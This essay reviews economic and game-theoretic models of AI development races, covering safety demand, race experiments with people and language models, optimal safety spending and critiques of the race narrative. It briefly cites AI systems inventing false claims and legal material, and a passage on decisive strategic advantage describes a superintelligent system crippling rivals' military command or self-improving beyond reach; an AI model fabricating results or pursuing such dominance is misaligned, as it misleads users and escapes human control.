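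Insurers see claims from many customers, so they could notice some failures that individual buyers miss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that fire insurers encouraged safer building materials and that a US insurance institute pushed carmakers to adopt automatic emergency braking. But insurers learned from fires and crashes that had already happened, and claims data can't reveal the risk of a catastrophe that has never occurred.

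### Do buyers reward safety?

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that buyers care about reliability, but gives little indication of how much they would pay for it. Moonshot advertised that the rate of false claims in its own stress test had fallen from 23.4 percent with K3 to 8.3 percent with K3.1 Pro, presumably because it thought customers cared. Legal material invented by AI systems has also created liability risks, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, so some professional users have a financial reason to want accurate systems.

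Buyers also reward speed, and a customer who values reliability can still switch to whichever capable product comes out first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors.

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing hints at what a company known for its concern about safety expects investors to value. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company warned in it that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By his account, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement,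 in which AI systems help build better ones. Because the prospectus addresses investors, it is only indirect evidence of what customers value.

Experiments could measure demand more directly. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) asked people to choose between hypothetical AI plans that differed in price, human review of conversations, use of conversations for training, and sponsored answers. Apart from price, these features concern privacy and advertising, not alignment. A similar experiment that also varied how often the assistant invents results would show how much people would pay to reduce that rate, which would help estimate R for the failures they can see.

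## Do people and AI models behave in race games as the theory predicts?

Most of the models so far assume that developers work out their best choice and expect their rivals to do the same. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever earns more. Researchers have since had people, and then AI models, play nearly the same race game.

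### Copying what pays

Developers race in pairs over W rounds. Safe work costs c per round, and unsafe work is s times as fast. The two developers split a small market benefit each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize B. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability p of a setback that destroys its own earnings, and one that is unsafe half the time has a probability of p/2.

Some developers are always safe and some always unsafe. Others are conditional, which means that they start safely and then copy their rival's last move. From time to time, a developer compares its average earnings per round with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

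1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is how much more the other earned and β is how closely developers follow success. If β is 0.1, a developer copies one that earned 10 points more 73 percent of the time, and one that earned 10 points less 27 percent of the time.

In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. Two safe developers get B/2 each. Two unsafe ones finish sooner, which the model counts as s times the earnings, so each expects (1 − p)sB/2. Both are therefore better off safe when

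p > 1 − 1/s.

For safety to spread, however, it must earn more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe developer gets B/2 from a safe rival and almost nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe developer expects (1 − p)sB against a safe rival and half that against an unsafe one. Safety therefore spreads only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, unsafe work spreads and earns developers more than safe work, so a rule against it would reduce their earnings. Between the thresholds, unsafe work still spreads, even though all developers would earn more if they all worked safely. Above 78 percent, safe work spreads without a rule. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent, because one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones.

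These thresholds are based only on the developers' earnings. If setbacks also harmed the public, a rule could be worthwhile at risks well below 33 percent. In the paper's supplement, the thresholds for short races stay the same when one developer's setback also destroys its rival's earnings. But in this model, a safe developer that has lost the prize to an unsafe one has almost nothing left to lose. A real developer could still lose an existing business, so the result doesn't show that shared danger is unimportant.

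In a long race, earnings from each round matter more than the prize, and the paper concludes that governments may sometimes need to encourage risk-taking. With the paper's settings and no chance of being caught, developers earn more when all are unsafe than when all are safe, until the risk of a setback reaches 50 percent. But conditional developers outcompete unsafe ones once the risk reaches 25 percent. The gap between these thresholds depends on a questionable payoff rule, under which a conditional developer that copies an unsafe rival gets the profits of unsafe work without any risk of a setback. If it ran the same risk as its rival, the 25 percent threshold would rise to 50 percent and the gap would close.

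### Influential developers and voluntary pledges

In the basic model, any developer can race against and copy any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* places developers on networks where they interact only with their neighbours. The results barely change on a grid where everyone has the same number of neighbours. But if a few developers have far more links than the rest, unsafe work becomes less common in short races, and the range of risks that calls for regulation becomes smaller but doesn't disappear.

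Well-connected developers are influential here because they earn from many races at once, so their neighbours copy them. When the researchers divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, the results were again close to those for the basic model. Making a few of the best-connected developers permanently safe led many others to follow. In long races, one such developer in a thousand was usually enough to convert everybody, even where risk-taking would have earned more. This offers limited support for Amodei's "race to the top", because developers in the model copy careful ones only if they see them prosper. The frontier AI industry also looks more like the basic model than like a large network with a few hubs, because it consists of a handful of companies that all compete with one another.

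A regulator may not know whether the risk in a particular race is high enough to justify a rule. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose letting pairs of rivals pledge to be safe and punishing only those that break the pledge, by slowing them down. Developers that refuse to pledge can work unsafely without penalty.

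When risk is low, most developers in this model refuse the pledge and work unsafely, because that earns them more. At intermediate risk, the most common strategy is to pledge, keep the promise and punish developers that break theirs. Refusing to pledge brings no advantage at this level of risk, because developers willing to pledge work unsafely against any rival that refuses. But if punishment slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers pledge and then cheat. Han and colleagues get similar results when an outside institution punishes cheats. The freedom to refuse does no harm in the model, but only because a setback hurts nobody except the developer that suffers it.

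### An experiment with people

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Each person played a company in a race against one other player. A safe choice moved the company 1 step, and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and it had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one.

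The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. An unsafe choice also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out that player's earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

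The table shows how often people chose unsafe work, alongside the prediction of an evolutionary model of this game and the choices of five language models. The figures for people exclude the first round.

| Player | Unsafe choices, 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
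| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The evolutionary model predicts that unsafe work will collapse at 90 percent because losing becomes better than winning. If both players are always unsafe, they tie and each expects only 6.8 points. A player who starts safely and then copies an unsafe rival finishes half a step behind, escapes the setback and expects 16.6 points. People did not behave this way. The model comes close to their choices only if players have a weak tendency to copy successful strategies and often try strategies at random. This is a weak test of the theory because it involves matching three averages by adding noise.

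Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to act more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but the difference was only 0.03 standard deviations. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict their choices in the race, but it did not.

The 10 percent group chose unsafe work more often than the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added this group after seeing that people were not behaving as predicted. South Africans made up 69 percent of it, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks.

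The researchers then looked for patterns they hadn't predicted. After a rival's unsafe choice, the odds that a player would choose unsafe work were 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. Part of this may reflect differences between pairs, since two reckless players will make similar choices even if neither is copying the other. An analysis that accounted for each pair's general level of risk-taking found a smaller effect. For a player who had just been safe, a rival's unsafe choice raised the odds by about a third, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

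Players who were behind also chose unsafe work more often than those who were ahead, but the pattern is less general than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. After a player's own unsafe choice, being further behind went with slightly lower odds of another. The rules also gave players who were behind a special reason to be unsafe, because only winners could suffer a setback. A player who expected to lose could therefore collect the higher payments for unsafe work at no risk.

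### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, published in August 2026, had copies of the same language model race each other. It tested the five models in the table and two from Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices among the models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was 22 percent for Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Opus 5 and 56 percent for people.

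Individual models also varied much less in how they played than people did. A clustering algorithm found eleven common patterns in the records of play, and people showed all of them. All of Opus 5's records fell into two patterns, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's into three. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe work about as often as people did, but more than half of its records fitted none of the patterns. Choosing unsafe work at a similar rate therefore doesn't make a model a good stand-in for people.

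Opus 5 came closest to the sharp switch the theory predicts. It was unsafe in nearly every decision at a maximum risk of 10 percent and in almost none at 90 percent. Its overall average implies that it was also mostly safe at 60 percent, where the evolutionary model predicts almost entirely unsafe work. At that level, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each and two who are always unsafe expect 27, so Opus 5 and its copy did better than the theory predicts.

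The models' choices depended heavily on their instructions. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which has language models play developers, regulators and users, also found that the results depended on which model played. Its models were less trusting and less cooperative than the players in a standard evolutionary game.

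Only the two OpenAI models played races with more than two companies. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84, 87 and 84 percent. Adding companies also changed the payments in each round and the length of the instructions, so we can't tell from these results whether having more rivals makes developers less careful.

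In these larger races, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When it was instructed to take risks, the pattern reversed, with unsafe choices 50 percent of the time when it was last and 63 percent when it was leading. The researchers suspect the pattern reversed because unsafe choices had put the more reckless players in the lead. The same problem affects any comparison of leading and trailing players in the human experiment, because their positions weren't randomly assigned.

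An AI model may also choose without understanding the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 37 percent about the current state of the race and 17 percent about expected payoffs. Its choices also changed when the researchers presented the same game with a different story.

### What the experiments can test

The human experiment supports the claim that people will take large risks in a race even when they know the odds. It can't show that competition caused them to, because every participant had a rival and unsafe work paid more in each round even without the prize. A comparison group playing alone for the same payments would help separate the effect of competition from that of the higher pay.

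Players responded to a rival's last move, which gives some support to models of conditional restraint, since these depend on developers reacting to one another. It doesn't show that rivals can keep up mutual restraint for long. Support for the theory of the dangerous laggard is weaker still. In that theory, a laggard risks disaster to avoid defeat, but a laggard in the experiment risked nothing unless it caught up.

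Several other claims remain untested. Participants could see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk, so the experiment can't show whether secrecy makes a race safer. They also couldn't spend anything on safety research to make later rounds less dangerous.

The small stakes and the choice of participants also make it harder to apply the results to companies. A participant who suffered a setback lost a few pounds, whereas the head of an AI company may have billions of dollars at stake, answers to a board and investors, and can negotiate with rivals over several years. Larger payments or participants with business experience would make the experiment more realistic, but a setback would still harm only the player who suffered it. Researchers could change that by making a winner's setback wipe out the loser's earnings too. Finishing second would then no longer keep a player safe,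 and the experiment could test whether people take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss.

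## How far does competitive safety spending fall short of what society would choose?

Participants in the race experiments could lose only their own earnings, but an AI catastrophe would also harm people outside the race. We therefore need a benchmark that includes those people to judge how far competitive safety spending falls short. Growth economists provide one by putting a monetary value on survival and comparing it with the cost of safety.

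### What is survival worth?

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person (about $85,000). *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this reasoning to the risk of extinction from AI.

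A society should keep spending on safety until the last dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of survival. As a ratio to consumption, the best amount to spend is

η × δ × V

where δ is the risk of extinction, η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by annual consumption. For rough lower bounds, Jones sets η at 0.01, δ at 1 percent and V at 180 ($10 million divided by $56,000). The result is 1.8 percent, or about $1,000 per person.

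To check this, suppose everyone is already paying $1,000. Paying 1 percent more costs each person $10 and reduces the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level, which is one chance in a million. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $10, the same as it costs.

### How much should a society spend?

In Jones's full model, spending becomes less effective as it grows. The baseline assumes that AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years and that spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable half. Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP each year for the ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best share averages 8.1 percent, although it is zero in a third of them.

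The baseline result fails Jones's own test, because spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, while cutting the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only about $33,000. The March 2025 version of the paper calculates the fall in risk from ten years of spending but includes the cost of only one year. The table compares its formula with a corrected one that includes the cost of all ten.

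| Assumptions | Best spending by Jones's formula (% of GDP a year) | Best spending with all ten years' costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk (baseline) | 15.8 | 0 |
| 1% risk, more effective spending | 12.5 | 0 |
| 1% risk, one future generation counts | 29.5 | 4.9 |
| 5% risk | 33 | 8.3 |
| 10% risk | 40 | 15.8 |

In the second row, spending a year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk instead of half. Optimal spending under Jones's formula is then lower, because less money is needed. It is also lower, at 7.2 percent, if spending a year's GDP removes only 20 percent, because the money achieves too little.

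With the correction, the answer depends much more on the initial risk. If the other baseline values are right, spending 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.6 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. People who accept those estimates should still want to spend heavily, even if they care only about their own lives.

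Counting future generations makes the most difference when the risk is low. In the table's third row, Jones adds one generation as large as the present population and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today. This raises the corrected figure from zero to 4.9 percent. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes without counting the distant future. They also warn that giving the distant future enough weight would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, which democratic governments could not accept.

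### How much risk is growth worth?

A society also has to decide how much danger to accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. In a simple model by Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a percentage g but carries a probability δ of extinction. Society should continue as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by annual consumption. In the United States, v is about 6. If g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, society should use the AI until people are rich enough for v to reach 10. If δ is 2 percent, it should not start, because the expected loss is already 12 percent of a year's consumption.

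How soon v reaches 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption improves people's lives by the same amount, society should continue for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a one-in-three risk of extinction. If there is a ceiling on how much consumption can improve a life, v rises faster. In Jones's central case with a ceiling, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

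With the same ceiling, Jones also considers a single gamble that raises annual growth from 2 to 10 percent, which is worth taking if the risk of extinction is below 4.9 percent. Even unlimited consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent. But if the AI also halves the ordinary death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk for the faster growth rises to 29 percent. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and they directly offset the chance of dying in a catastrophe.

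Giving more weight to the future can therefore lower or raise the acceptable risk. In one of Jones's examples with unlimited consumption, it lowers that risk to 3.1 percent if lifespans stay the same, but raises it to 91 percent if the death rate halves. Such high figures come from treating the choice as all-or-nothing. A society that could get the same cures a few years later at a lower risk would have much less reason to accept the higher risk now, and Jones notes that waiting for safety work may be best.

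### When faster growth lowers the risk

Wealth also changes how much safety a society wants. In Jones's case with a ceiling, doubling consumption raises v from 6 to 13, so people will give up a larger share of their income to stay alive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this effect to argue that faster growth can lower the total risk of catastrophe even if every new technology is dangerous.

In the 2024 version of their model, a planner chooses what fraction x of the available consumption people actually enjoy. If A is the level of technology, consumption is A × x and the hazard is proportional to

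A^α × x^β

where β is larger than α. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard doubles. If society instead keeps its consumption at the old level, x halves and the hazard falls by half. Society could even consume up to 41 percent more than before without raising the hazard.

A poor society accepts new dangers because it badly needs more consumption. As it gets richer, it gives up more consumption for safety, so the hazard can rise for a while and then fall. Faster growth shortens the dangerous period. It also makes people more careful before they become rich, because they have a better future to lose. According to the December 2025 abstract, the growth rate that minimizes risk is usually positive and may be high.

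Growth can still be too fast if running many risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another. 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from the 2025 paper that makes this exception. For example, suppose the annual hazard is a + bg², where a is the danger that already exists, g is the speed of progress and b measures the danger from experiments. Each unit of progress takes 1/g years, so the total risk per unit is a/g + bg. This risk is lowest when g is the square root of a/b, because going slower prolongs the existing danger and going faster adds too much danger from experiments. *Strategy* nevertheless concludes that danger is a reason to speed up, which the passage it quotes doesn't support.

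Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for faster growth depends on someone choosing precautions on behalf of everyone at risk. In a race, the public may become richer and want more safety, but the developers still choose their own precautions and may see growth mainly as a larger prize for winning. The argument is also about speeding up all technologies together, whereas a race between AI developers may advance AI faster than protective technology.

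### Waiting to learn

A planner may want to wait even when a new technology looks worthwhile on average. Jones reports that Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show that waiting can be the best policy when the technology could cause irreversible harm.

Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, and society will find out whether it is after a year. If it is harmless, adopting it now is worth 110 and adopting it next year is worth 100. If it is harmful, adopting it now causes a permanent loss of 300. Adopting it now is worth 69 on average, while waiting is worth 90. If society could undo the harm at a total loss of only 20, adopting it now would be worth 97, which is better than waiting.

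Even without a rival, a company that received all the benefits but bore only a tenth of the permanent damage would expect a payoff of 96 from immediate adoption, so it would go ahead when society would prefer to wait.

Danger can also make people less willing to invest in safety, even without competition. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that people become more impatient as existential risk rises. For instance, if the hazard is 10 percent a year, there is only a 37 percent chance that anyone will be around to benefit from a safety project that takes ten years.

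### Two different shortfalls

Competing developers' safety spending can fall short of what society would choose in two ways. The racing shortfall is the difference between what developers spend in a race and what they would choose together. The public shortfall is the difference between that joint choice and what society would choose. A merger or binding pact between all the developers could remove the racing shortfall but would leave the public shortfall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the public shortfall when it warns that companies may invest too little in preventing harm to third parties.

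Most published comparisons measure the racing shortfall, even when they call the benchmark a social planner. In Gan's model, a common rule lowers risk from 75 to 6 percent, but the calculation counts only the developers' payoffs. The planner in *Strategic Preemption* also counts only the two players' payoffs. In the earlier example, this planner waits until an AI is worth 220 to the players. If the planner also counted a loss of 1,000 to the public from a catastrophe, that threshold would rise to 1,220. If the public also gained as much from a safe AI as the two players do, the threshold would be 610.

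A planner who counts only the players' payoffs leaves out nearly everyone if the players are companies. If the players are the United States and China, and their payoffs include the welfare of all their citizens, the planner still leaves out other countries and future generations.

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a student thesis, combines Jones's growth model with the 2013 race model. It is an unfinished draft, so it is more useful for showing how the two literatures fit together than as evidence. Two teams, which may be countries or labs, choose how much AI to use, and the loser consumes 30 percent less than the winner. If the value of consumption has no ceiling, the planner accepts a 33 percent risk of extinction. With a small gap between the teams, the race produces a 75 percent risk and leaves people worse off than if nobody had developed AI. With the ceiling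 from Jones's central case, the thesis's formulas give a risk of 4 percent for the planner and 12 percent for the race.

| Source | Result of racing | Benchmark | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | 75% risk | 6% risk under a common rule | Racing shortfall |
| *Strategic Preemption* | Deploy when the AI is worth 20 | Deploy when it is worth 220 | Racing shortfall |
| Currie | 75% risk | 33% risk | Racing shortfall |
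| Jones (2025) | Not modelled | 15.8% of GDP, before correction | Neither |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Not modelled | A positive growth rate | Neither |

Sometimes the only shortfall is the public one. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a hazard of 0.3, the firms would choose to race even if they decided together.

### How large is the public shortfall?

The pace the public would choose depends on how much it would lose from a month's delay compared with a catastrophe. The public has far more to lose in a catastrophe than the developers do, but that alone doesn't mean it would want a slower pace, because it also has more to gain from safe AI and so loses more from delay. If both losses were a thousand times as large for the public as for the developers, the two groups would want the same pace.

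Gan's and Jones's models together give a rough estimate. Under Gan's common rule, developers acting together accept another month of delay if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percent. Suppose that AI would raise annual growth from 2 to 10 percent and halve a death rate of 1 percent a year. By Jones's 2023 formulas, society would then lose about 0.05 percent of what it has at stake from a month's delay if the value of consumption has a ceiling, and about 0.09 percent if it doesn't. Society would therefore accept the delay for a smaller cut in the hazard than developers acting together would. Racing developers require a cut of 8.3 percent, so the racing shortfall is much larger. The common rule lowers the risk to 6 percent, so the public shortfall is at most 6 percentage points.

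This estimate assumes that developers would lose everything they have at stake in a catastrophe. If they would lose only a tenth of it while the public lost everything, even developers acting together would require each month of delay to reduce the danger at least ten times more than if they stood to lose everything. The public shortfall is therefore likely to matter most for disasters that developers could survive.

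The public would also have to give up some AI services. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a plan in which a developer first uses all its computing power for safety research, for up to a year, and then follows its normal development path. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to keep to the original pace. It can put the rest into safety.

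Under a cautious assumption about how productive safety research is, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose all the services they would have received in the first two years, and over five years they lose 13 percent of the services' total value. Even if those services were worth as much as everything Americans now consume, the five-year loss would be about $36,000 per person. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, reducing the risk by 67 percentage points is worth $6.7 million per person at the value the government places on a life. The benefit to the public would exceed the loss even if the true risk were a hundredth of Gan's figure.

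A government could still choose less safety than the world as a whole would want. According to a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), markets and governments both underinvest because benefits go to future generations and other countries. If a country with 4 percent of the world's population paid the whole cost of safety research, 96 percent of the people the research protected would live elsewhere.

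## What if the race has no finish line and no single prize?

In most of the models so far, the race ends at a definite point and the winner receives something the others don't. Critics of the idea of an AI race, usually writing about the United States and China, deny both assumptions, which would mean that developers are taking risks for a prize that doesn't exist.

### The case against a finish line

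*The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, describes the US government as treating AI like the space race, with a single finish line and a single victor. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2025, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that the comparison with earlier technological races is wrong. The Manhattan Project had a real finish line, because nobody could doubt that an atomic bomb had exploded, and the bomb changed world politics almost immediately. They argued that AGI has no such threshold, and commentators were already disagreeing about whether OpenAI's o3 model was AGI.

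Kapoor and Narayanan expect the benefits of AI to come from adoption, which took decades for electricity and computing because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganise. If they are right, a country would gain more by using AI widely than by inventing it first. China's government seems to be aiming for wide use. Its main AI plan concentrates on spreading AI across industries and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

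Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, add that leads are short because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and revealed little about its methods. But the release showed rivals that the approach worked, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Rivals can also train their models on a leader's outputs, hire its researchers or steal its files. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, because they depend on factories and practical know-how, which are harder to copy than an algorithm.

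### Can talk of a race start one?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examined the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and conflict between countries. Transformer reports that Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because the idea could be self-fulfilling. Arbel and Tokson describe how this could happen. Each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response, and every round seems to confirm that the race is real.

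Talk can decide the outcome of a stag hunt, but it makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example with a 20 percent risk of doom, a player should hold back if it is at least 44 percent confident that its rival will. Speeches that lowered its confidence from 60 to 30 percent would make it race, even though the technology had not changed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the contest, and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

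A race that began because developers mistakenly believed in a finish line can still be dangerous. Persuading one developer that there is no finish line would not slow a rival that still believed in one.

### How a small lead could last

The main reply to the critics is that AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a lasting one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats this as a key issue, because fear of a rival gaining a decisive advantage might drive otherwise responsible people to cut corners. A Lowy Institute article traces the term "decisive strategic advantage" to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where it means enough of a lead to dominate the world. A superintelligent system might provide such a lead by crippling an opponent's military command through cyberattacks, or by improving itself until nobody could match its owner's science. The article's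 author doubts that this will happen.

Gan's takeoff period shows how such a lead could grow. Suppose one lab starts three months before another and both follow the 18-month path. The leader is ahead by only 4 percent of the capability index when the second lab starts, but by about half the index when it finishes. The lead is still three months, but research has sped up so much that a lab now covers about half the index in that time.

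The follower will still finish three months later unless something stops it. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could win a military AI race for good only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into permanent submission. Reaching a certain level of capability would not end the race unless the leader used that capability in one of these ways.

Arbel and Tokson also doubt that self-improvement would make a lead last. They expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the eventual limits, so rivals that started the same process later would catch up. The disagreement is about how growth would change over time. If capability doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the leader 19 percent more capable than its follower. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to a month, the same lead makes it eight times as capable, but only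 until growth slows again. If the burst of growth is short, the leader would have little time to act on its advantage.

In AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that self-improvement might be possible and might have some sudden effects, and they recommend early warning systems for it. Their argument about slow adoption is also weaker for AI research than for the rest of the economy, because a hospital may need years to reorganise around a new model, while an AI lab can use it in its own research as soon as training ends.

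### What changing leaders show

In late 2026, no developer held first place for long. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at the end of October. Three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were some months behind. This supports the critics' claim that followers catch up, at least among products that customers can buy.

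It is much weaker evidence about what will happen once AI does most AI research. Rankings cover released models, and the leading labs have stronger ones they haven't released. Followers also catch up partly by copying what leaders sell, so a leader that kept its best model for its own research would leave them less to copy. A better warning sign would be rivals taking longer to match a capability, counted from when the leader first had it internally.

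Frequent changes of leader also show that the race is close, and closeness can matter more than the size of the prize. In the 2013 model with public information, a leader that is 0.05 ahead with an enmity of 0.8 chooses a safety level of about 0.06. Halving the enmity raises the safety level only to about 0.13, so the winner still causes a catastrophe seven times out of eight.

### A smaller prize or a softer contest

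The critics' claims make more difference in Gan's model, where speed improves a lab's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. If a late arrival can still win customers, the contest is less decisive. If the leader earns little more than its rivals, the prize is a smaller share of what the industry has at stake. The table shows the effects of changing the contest's decisiveness and the prize's share separately, with the chances of winning calculated from Gan's contest formula.

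| Case | Chance of winning for a lab a year ahead of two level rivals | Prize compared with the business each lab keeps | Computing power in capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 33% | 3 times | 0.33% | 12% |
| Half the decisiveness | 44% | 3 times | 8% | 49% |
| Half the prize share | 55% | Equal | 8% | 49% |
| Baseline | 55% | 3 times | 50% | 75% |
| One and a half times the prize share | 55% | 9 times | 95% | 81% |
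| Twice the decisiveness | 75% | 3 times | 95% | 81% |

Halving decisiveness has the same effect as halving the prize's share, because the racing hurdle depends on the product of the two. A lab cares about a month's head start only to the extent that it improves the lab's odds of winning and that winning is worth something. Raising either quantity matters less than cutting it, because labs that already put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research can't go any faster.

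Gan describes two limits. At one, a lottery decides who wins the prize, regardless of when each lab arrives. At the other, the race is winner-take-all, and the first lab to arrive is almost certain to win. The cases in between describe markets where arriving first helps but customers can switch to a later model.

If the critics are right about both the contest and the prize, the risk should be well below Gan's baseline. But labs act on what they expect to win, so a lab that wrongly believes the race is winner-take-all will behave as if it were. Learning afterwards that the prize was small would come too late to remove the danger.

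### Races with several stages

A race may also consist of several steps, with the prize only at the end. Harris and Vickers modelled such a race in 1987, in which firms adjust their effort as their positions change. In a simplified example, two firms each need two breakthroughs, and the first to have both wins 100. Each unit of effort costs 1, and a firm's chance of making the next breakthrough equals its share of their combined effort.

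Both firms start with an effort of about 16. After one makes the first breakthrough, its effort falls to about 14, while its rival's falls to about 5 because the rival now has to win twice in a row. If the rival catches up, both raise their effort to 25. The first breakthrough earns nothing by itself, but the firm that makes it can expect a payoff of about 67 from the rest of the race, compared with less than 2 for its rival. Firms can therefore compete intensely for intermediate milestones that don't end the race.

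Knowledge leaks weaken this competition. If the follower has an even chance of copying the first breakthrough for free before the next contest begins, both firms put half as much effort into that breakthrough. If copying is certain, neither makes any effort, since each would rather wait for the other. But they compete just as hard for the final breakthrough if the winner gets the prize before anyone can copy it. If effort means speed gained by cutting precautions, leaks would make the early stages safer and leave the last one as dangerous as before. In Gan's baseline, most of the danger is near the end.

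### Racing without end

If there is no last stage either, developers compete for continuing profits, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A firm can resume after a pause, so the cost of pausing depends on whether it can catch up. Suppose a month's pause costs a developer 10 percent of its profits until it catches up. If catching up takes six months, the pause costs 60 percent of one month's profits. If the developer never catches up, it loses 10 percent of its future profits, a loss worth 40 months' profits at Gan's discount rate. The critics' claim that followers catch up is therefore also a reason to think developers can afford restraint.

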